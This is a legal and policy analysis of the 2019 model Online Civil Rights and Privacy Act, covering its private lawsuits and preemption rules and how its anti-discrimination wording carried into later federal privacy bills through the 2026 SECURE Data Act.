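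The model bill would give lawyers a much larger incentive, because a plaintiff could seek $16,500 per violation without proving financial loss. But the Constitution would limit such suits. Brennan discussed *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), in which the Supreme Court held that breaking a statute does not always cause the concrete injury that a federal suit requires. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court held that every member of a class must have such an injury to recover damages. The model bill sends private suits to federal court, so runners whose health records the app sold would have a much better chance than people who only received an incomplete privacy notice.

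Brody and his allies, including the Leadership Conference in *Address Data-driven Discrimination, Protect Civil Rights*, see private lawsuits as a way to enforce the law when agencies do not act. The FTC's decision in August 2026 to abandon disparate-impact claims supports their argument.

Fitzgerald pointed out that agencies usually pursue systemic problems, so a person whose deletion request a company ignored would have no recourse. She also noted that several federal privacy laws already allow private suits with fixed damages, including those on credit reports, video rentals and drivers' records. Brody argued in 2022 that statutory and punitive damages under other laws had deterred especially harmful companies. If he is right, such suits can be useful even when consumers receive small payments.

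Brennan cites the federal law on children's online privacy, which does not allow private suits, as an example of good agency enforcement. By his count, the FTC had brought more than 30 cases under it by 2019. The law took effect in 2000, so that is only one or two cases a year.

The two sides also disagree about giving companies time to correct violations. Fitzgerald objected that the SECURE Data Act would let a company avoid penalties by fixing a violation within 45 days of a warning, even if the violation had already caused harm. The model bill has no such grace period.

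Private suits seem most justified for discrimination and misuse of sensitive data, where the injury can be serious and the government may not act. They seem less justified for technical errors. Lower damages for minor violations would have addressed much of Brennan's objection without leaving enforcement to agencies alone.

### The dispute over state law

Section 14 would preempt a state law only if it was inconsistent with the federal one and the FTC had determined, case by case, that federal law displaced it. The FTC could not presume that a stricter state law was inconsistent. Maryland's limits on data collection would therefore probably survive. Section 14 also lists state laws that the bill would not preempt, including those on civil rights, consumer protection, workers' privacy and data breaches.

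Six months after the model bill came out, 51 chief executives of large companies signed a letter asking Congress for a comprehensive national privacy law, according to the Business Roundtable (2019). In a later letter to Representative Brett Guthrie, the Business Roundtable asked for the opposite of the model bill's terms: full preemption of state and local rules on companies' use of personal information, and no private right of action.

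Crenshaw argued that differing state laws confuse consumers and are especially costly for small businesses. He cited a 2022 estimate that a patchwork of 50 state privacy laws could cost the economy $1 trillion, including $200 billion for small businesses. But he also reported that 20 states had adopted the same basic approach, which suggests that state laws vary less than the estimate assumes. Representative Gus Bilirakis complained at the June 2026 hearing that Americans' protection depends on where they live. A federal minimum would also help people in states without privacy laws, without requiring other states to weaken theirs.

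Fitzgerald listed eight federal privacy laws that let states go further and said that no wave of state laws had followed. In *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), state attorneys general and privacy authorities likewise asked Congress for "a floor, not a ceiling," so that states could keep adapting to new technology. Laroia and Brody had similarly written in 2019 that state attorneys general often deal with problems long before the federal government does.

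Businesses could still reasonably object to the model bill. Fitzgerald argued that a high federal standard would automatically bring most companies into line with state law, but the model bill's general limit on data use is looser than Maryland's, so national companies would have to follow both. If two laws conflicted, a company might also have to wait for an FTC decision to know which one to obey.

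In its *Lawyers Committee Submission to House Privacy Working Group* (2025), the Lawyers' Committee again asked for a private right of action and no preemption of state privacy or civil rights laws. EPIC has been more willing to compromise. Fitzgerald testified that EPIC supported two earlier bipartisan bills despite their preemption rules because it considered their protections largely stronger than existing state law.

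## How was the bill received, and what reached later federal bills?

No member of Congress is known to have introduced the full model bill. But a month after it came out, a senator introduced a bill that repeated its main bans on discrimination almost word for word. The leading federal privacy bills kept a civil rights section until June 2024.

### Reception in 2019

The earliest known press items were copies of the organizations' announcement. Targeted News Service redistributed Free Press' *Release Proposed 'Online Civil Rights and Privacy Act' to Combat Data Discrimination* (2019) on March 12, the day after the release, and an insurance news site carried it. The Tennessee Tribune's *Online Civil Rights and Privacy Act Proposed* repeated the announcement for readers of the Black press. None of these items gives an independent opinion of the bill.

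Independent reporting on the model bill and published critiques of it, in the press or law reviews, seem scarce, though this is only an impression. Journalists did cover its ideas once members of Congress put them into their own bills. In April 2019, for example, Next TV's *Sen. Markey Introduces Bill of Rights* highlighted the proposal to treat online businesses as public accommodations, which Clarke and Brody had made the year before.

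### The same words in Congress

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced his bill on April 11, 2019, with no co-sponsors, according to LegiScan's *Privacy Bill of Rights Act* (2019). Section 11 of the U.S. Senate's *Privacy Bill of Rights Act* contains both of the model bill's main bans. Like Section 3(a) of the model bill, it covers "advertising, marketing, soliciting, offering, selling, leasing, licensing, renting, or otherwise commercially contracting for" opportunities, and it lists the same thirteen protected characteristics in the same order. Its ban on discrimination among customers lists the same ten characteristics as Section 3(b). The definitions of an online public accommodation also match, except that Markey's bill uses "entity" where the model bill uses "business."

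Markey added finance and health care to the list of opportunities, which filled a gap in Section 3(a). But he left out the test for disparate impact, the machine learning presumption, the protections for voters, the duty to interrupt violations and the audits for discrimination.

Markey's bans would also have taken effect less directly than Section 3, which would itself make discrimination illegal. His bill required the FTC to write a regulation against discrimination within a year. If the FTC had missed the deadline, people would have had no discrimination rule to sue under.

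Once the rule existed, individuals could have sued under Markey's bill in any court with jurisdiction, possibly including state courts. The bill also declared every violation of a person's data rights an "injury in fact," the kind of harm a plaintiff must show to sue in federal court. The Supreme Court's later decision in *TransUnion* makes it doubtful that federal courts would accept that declaration, but state courts do not have to follow the federal rule. The model bill allows private suits only in federal courts, so Markey's version might have helped more people have their cases heard.

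In November 2019, Representatives Anna Eshoo and Zoe Lofgren, California Democrats, introduced the *Online Privacy Act of 2019* in the U.S. House. Its Section 208 has the same heading as Section 3(a), "Discrimination in economic opportunities," and the same list of verbs from "advertising" to "renting." But its list of opportunities matches Markey's in content and order. The drafters may have worked from both texts, or from another draft that combined them.

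Eshoo and Lofgren dropped biometric information and source of income from the protected characteristics and applied a single list to both bans. Their bill would have barred an online store from treating customers worse for having children, which Section 3 would allow, but only if the store counted as a public accommodation. Neither Section 208 nor the bill's general definitions settle whether it would. A proposed Digital Privacy Agency would have had to decide that by regulation, or courts would have faced the question, which they have answered inconsistently under Title II.

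Both bills keep the phrase about making opportunities unavailable that supports disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so a court might have recognized such claims under these bills too. But neither bill states a test for disparate impact, so the court would have had to choose one. The women in the engineering ad example also could not have relied on the machine learning presumption.

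COPRA was the third Democratic bill of the year. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington and three colleagues, including Markey, introduced it on December 3, and it died after referral to committee, according to LegiScan's *Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act* (2019). COPRA also had a civil rights section covering both economic opportunities and public accommodations. Laura Moy of Georgetown Law praised the bill for directly addressing discrimination, according to Common Dreams' *Expert Says Senate Democrats' Sweeping Online Privacy Bill Answers Public Demand* (2019).

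### How good is the evidence of influence?

Similar wording does not necessarily show that a later bill borrowed from the 2019 bill, because drafters often reuse language from older laws. The phrase "goods, services, facilities, privileges, advantages" comes from Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and "otherwise make unavailable" comes from the Fair Housing Act of 1968. A later bill could have taken either phrase directly from those laws.

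The model bill also shares text with an earlier draft. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Federal Baseline Privacy Legislation Discussion Draft* (2018), published three months before the model bill, would give people a right to "dispute the accuracy or completeness" of data used to decide their eligibility for credit, insurance, housing or employment. Section 6 of the model bill contains nearly the same right in nearly the same words. If a later bill included that right, the wording alone would not show which draft it came from.

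The list of thirteen characteristics is much better evidence. It includes "biometric information", which is odd because civil rights laws do not usually treat a fingerprint or face scan as a trait like race or religion. Two drafters working independently would be unlikely to both add it and place it between familial status and lawful source of income. Given the dates, Markey's office very probably used the model bill or an early draft of it, although both texts could have had an unpublished common source.

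Markey, Eshoo and Lofgren do not appear to have credited the model bill in public. Markey said his bill "puts discriminatory data uses out of bounds," according to Common Dreams' *More Just and Equitable Future* (2019). That statement describes the same aim as the model bill but does not explain where his text came from. His office's announcement, *The Privacy Bill of Rights Act includes privacy protections for all consumers*, quoted Laroia praising the ban on discrimination, which suggests contact between his office and one of the two organizations behind the model bill.

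The organizations connected their draft to the later federal bills. Free Press Action praised Markey's ban in *The Privacy Bill of Rights Act Protects People* and noted that it and the Lawyers' Committee had released draft legislation "addressing these issues" earlier that year. It reused the passage almost unchanged for the Eshoo-Lofgren bill in *The Eshoo-Lofgren Online Privacy Act Recognizes That Privacy Rights Are Civil Rights* (2019). Free Press Action did not say in either statement that the congressional drafters had copied anything.

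Brody spoke for the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law when it endorsed Markey's bill. In its statement, *Supports Comprehensive Privacy Bill Prohibiting Data Discrimination*, he urged Congress to stop companies from using personal data to discriminate by traits such as race or gender. The organization's statement on COPRA, *Supports the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act*, listed features that the model bill also has, including private lawsuits, a ban on forced arbitration and protection for state civil rights laws. It mentioned the model bill separately, near the end.

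Advocates benefit from being seen as the source of a bill, and many groups wanted private suits and strong state laws, so claims of credit and shared policy goals are weak evidence of influence. The case for influence is strong for Markey's bill because the wording supports it. It is fairly strong for the Eshoo-Lofgren bill, though the text may have come through Markey's bill. For COPRA, the endorsements show agreement on policy but not who wrote the text.

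### ADPPA and the committee vote

ADPPA gave the approach its best chance of becoming law. Two Democrats and two Republicans sponsored it in the House. Its Section 207, "Civil rights and algorithms," would have barred companies from using data in ways that discriminate in access to goods or services on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability. The section kept the phrase "otherwise makes unavailable" but little of the model bill's distinctive wording.

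Brody testified on a draft of ADPPA before a House subcommittee on June 14, 2022. He called the civil rights section strong and said it would cover biased face recognition and social media algorithms that disadvantage creators of color. He pointed out that it exempted noncommercial activities and private clubs, as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 does. Those exemptions would have made ADPPA easier to defend against a free speech challenge than the model bill. Brody did not mention the model bill in his written statement.

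ADPPA would have required companies to test algorithms for disparate impacts. This duty was weaker than the model bill's three-step test, which people could use to win a case. It also covered fewer companies. The model bill would require a company with 51 workers to audit its systems, but ADPPA's main assessments applied only to "large data holders." The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) defined these as companies with at least $250 million in annual revenue that handled data on more than five million people or devices and sensitive data on more than 200,000.

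Unlike the model bill, ADPPA also excluded information that an employer collected in hiring and used only for that purpose. An employer that screened résumés with a biased algorithm would still have been subject to Title VII, but probably not to ADPPA.

Brody mainly criticized the bill's restrictions on private suits. People would have had to wait four years after the law took effect before suing, and could not have recovered punitive or fixed damages. They could not have sued at all over a breach of the bill's limits on data collection, which he considered its core protection.

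He also described several procedural traps. One provision barred people from asking a company for money until certain conditions were met. Read literally, he said, it would have stopped customers from requesting refunds and businesses from sending each other invoices. Another would have taken away people's right to sue if they left a specific sentence out of their first complaint to a company. This provision also appeared to let a whole class of people lose their rights because of one person's mistake.

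The committee later cut the four-year wait to two. The Congressional Research Service noted that Cantwell, who by then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, still saw "major enforcement holes" in the bill. Her opposition mattered because the bill would have had to go through her committee.

The official record shows that ADPPA left committee, although some press accounts say it never did. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 on July 20, 2022, according to LegiScan's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022). EPIC's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Advances in Congress* (2022) gives the same count. The committee filed its report on December 30, recommending that the House pass the bill. That Congress ended four days later without a full House vote on the bill.

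### APRA and the exception for outreach

APRA, the bipartisan proposal of 2024, at first kept the civil rights provisions. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's discussion draft of the *American Privacy Rights Act*, the civil rights section had the same title as ADPPA's, and the next section covered opting out of consequential decisions by algorithms.

Brody supported a federal privacy law when he testified in April 2024, but he objected to APRA's exception for outreach. In 2022 he had described a similar exception in ADPPA without objecting to it. That exception would have let companies use data on protected characteristics to diversify a pool of applicants, candidates or customers.

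An exception like this can undermine the ban. Suppose the owner of an apartment building in a mostly Black neighborhood advertises it only to white renters. The owner could claim to be diversifying the applicant pool, even though this would keep Black renters from hearing about the apartments.

The model bill's outreach exception is narrower. It covers only advertising, marketing and soliciting, so the owner could not use it to choose among people who had already applied.

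The exception also does not cover predatory advertising. In another case that Brody raised in 2022, he said that Ashford University, a mostly online, for-profit school, had deliberately aimed its ads at Black, Latino and low-income students. By his figures, about 70 percent of Black students who borrow to attend Ashford or other for-profit colleges default within ten years. Under the model bill, a court could find such ads predatory and reject a school's defense that they diversify its student body.

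The apartment owner is harder to exclude from the exception. The model bill does not define "underrepresented," and white renters are underrepresented in that neighborhood even though they are not in the wider housing market. A court would probably rule that the campaign did not meet the exception's requirement to be "fair," but it would be relying on one undefined word. The drafters could have avoided the problem by allowing targeted ads only in addition to general advertising.

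In June 2024 a new House version of APRA dropped the civil rights section and the opt-out from consequential decisions but kept a section on private suits. The Lawyers' Committee opposed the revised bill, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee canceled a vote planned for June 27. The Lawyers' Committee had supported ADPPA's progress even though Brody considered its provisions for private suits weak, so it seems to have been more willing to compromise on enforcement than on the ban on discrimination.

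### A model law for AI

By then the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had written a second model law, the *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), which applies the civil rights approach to algorithms, including the large language models that generate text for chatbots. Like the 2019 bill, it targets discriminatory outcomes and is meant to cover technologies that do not exist yet. The Lawyers' Committee said it had surveyed existing AI proposals and adopted concepts from them, so the new bill cannot be traced to the 2019 one alone. No member of Congress appears to have introduced it under its own name. Markey introduced an Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act in September 2024 with the Lawyers' Committee's support, but Congress did not pass it.

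### The SECURE Data Act

House Republicans took a different approach in April 2026 with the *SECURE Data Act*, whose stated purpose is to establish a national framework for privacy rights and data protection. The bill has no civil rights section, does not allow private suits and would broadly preempt state law.

| Bill | Discrimination | Disparate impact | Private suits | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
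| Model bill (2019) | Bans covering opportunities, customers and voters | Three-step test | Yes | Only inconsistent state laws, after an FTC decision |
| Privacy Bill of Rights Act (2019) | FTC rules covering opportunities and customers | No test | Yes | No clause on state law |
| Online Privacy Act (2019) | Bans covering opportunities and customers | No test | Yes | No section on state law |
| COPRA (2019) | Bans covering opportunities and customers | Companies assess algorithms | Yes | State civil rights and consumer laws survive |
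| ADPPA (2022) | Ban covering goods and services | Large companies test for it | Limited and delayed | Broad, with exceptions |
| APRA (before June 2024) | Ban covering goods and services | Large companies test for it | Yes | Broad, with exceptions |
| APRA (June 2024) | No civil rights section | None | Yes | Broad, with exceptions |
| SECURE Data Act (2026) | No civil rights section | None | No | Broad |

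At a House hearing in June 2026, supporters defended the bill largely on the grounds that it would set a uniform national standard. Representative Gus Bilirakis, who made that argument, had also sponsored ADPPA in 2022. That bill combined a national standard with a ban on discrimination, so a uniform law can include civil rights protections.

Fitzgerald criticized the bill for its loose limits on data use, its grace period for violations and its lack of a private right to sue. The lack of private suits is more serious because the bill has no civil rights section. A person who suspects discrimination through data would still have to rely on older civil rights laws, which have the gaps Brody had described to Congress. The bill's preemption of state law could make matters worse if courts treated a state ban on discriminatory data use as a privacy rule, a danger Laroia and Brody had warned about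 in 2019.

StateScoop, a news site that covers technology in state government, reported on September 25, 2026 that Congress was unlikely to pass the bill that year.
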